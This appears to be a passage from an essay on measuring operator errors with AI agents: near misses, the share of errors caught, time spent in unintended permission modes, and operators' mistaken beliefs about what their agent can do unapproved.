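Near misses, where someone catches the error before it does harm, provide more data. But their number is ambiguous, as this invented example shows:

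| | Near misses | Wrong-target actions | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new signal | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| After it | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Near misses doubled because operators were catching more of their errors, so the share of errors caught is a more useful measure than the number of near misses. Near misses can't be identified from the logs alone, because people cancel commands for many reasons. After a cancellation, the software could display the question "Was this the system you meant to change?"

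A third measure is how long agents spend in unintended modes, such as the hours bypass-permissions mode stays on after the job that needed it ends. A record of settings isn't enough to measure this, because it doesn't show whether the operator meant to use the mode.

Most of the time that operators spend mistaken about an agent leaves no trace because nothing goes wrong. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a Tesla driver only discovered that Autopilot was off when the experimenter asked for it to be turned back on. "I thought it was on," the driver said. A company could find similar cases by occasionally asking operators what their agent can do without approval and comparing their answers with the agent's effective permissions. It should ask each operator only rarely, because the question also reminds them to check.
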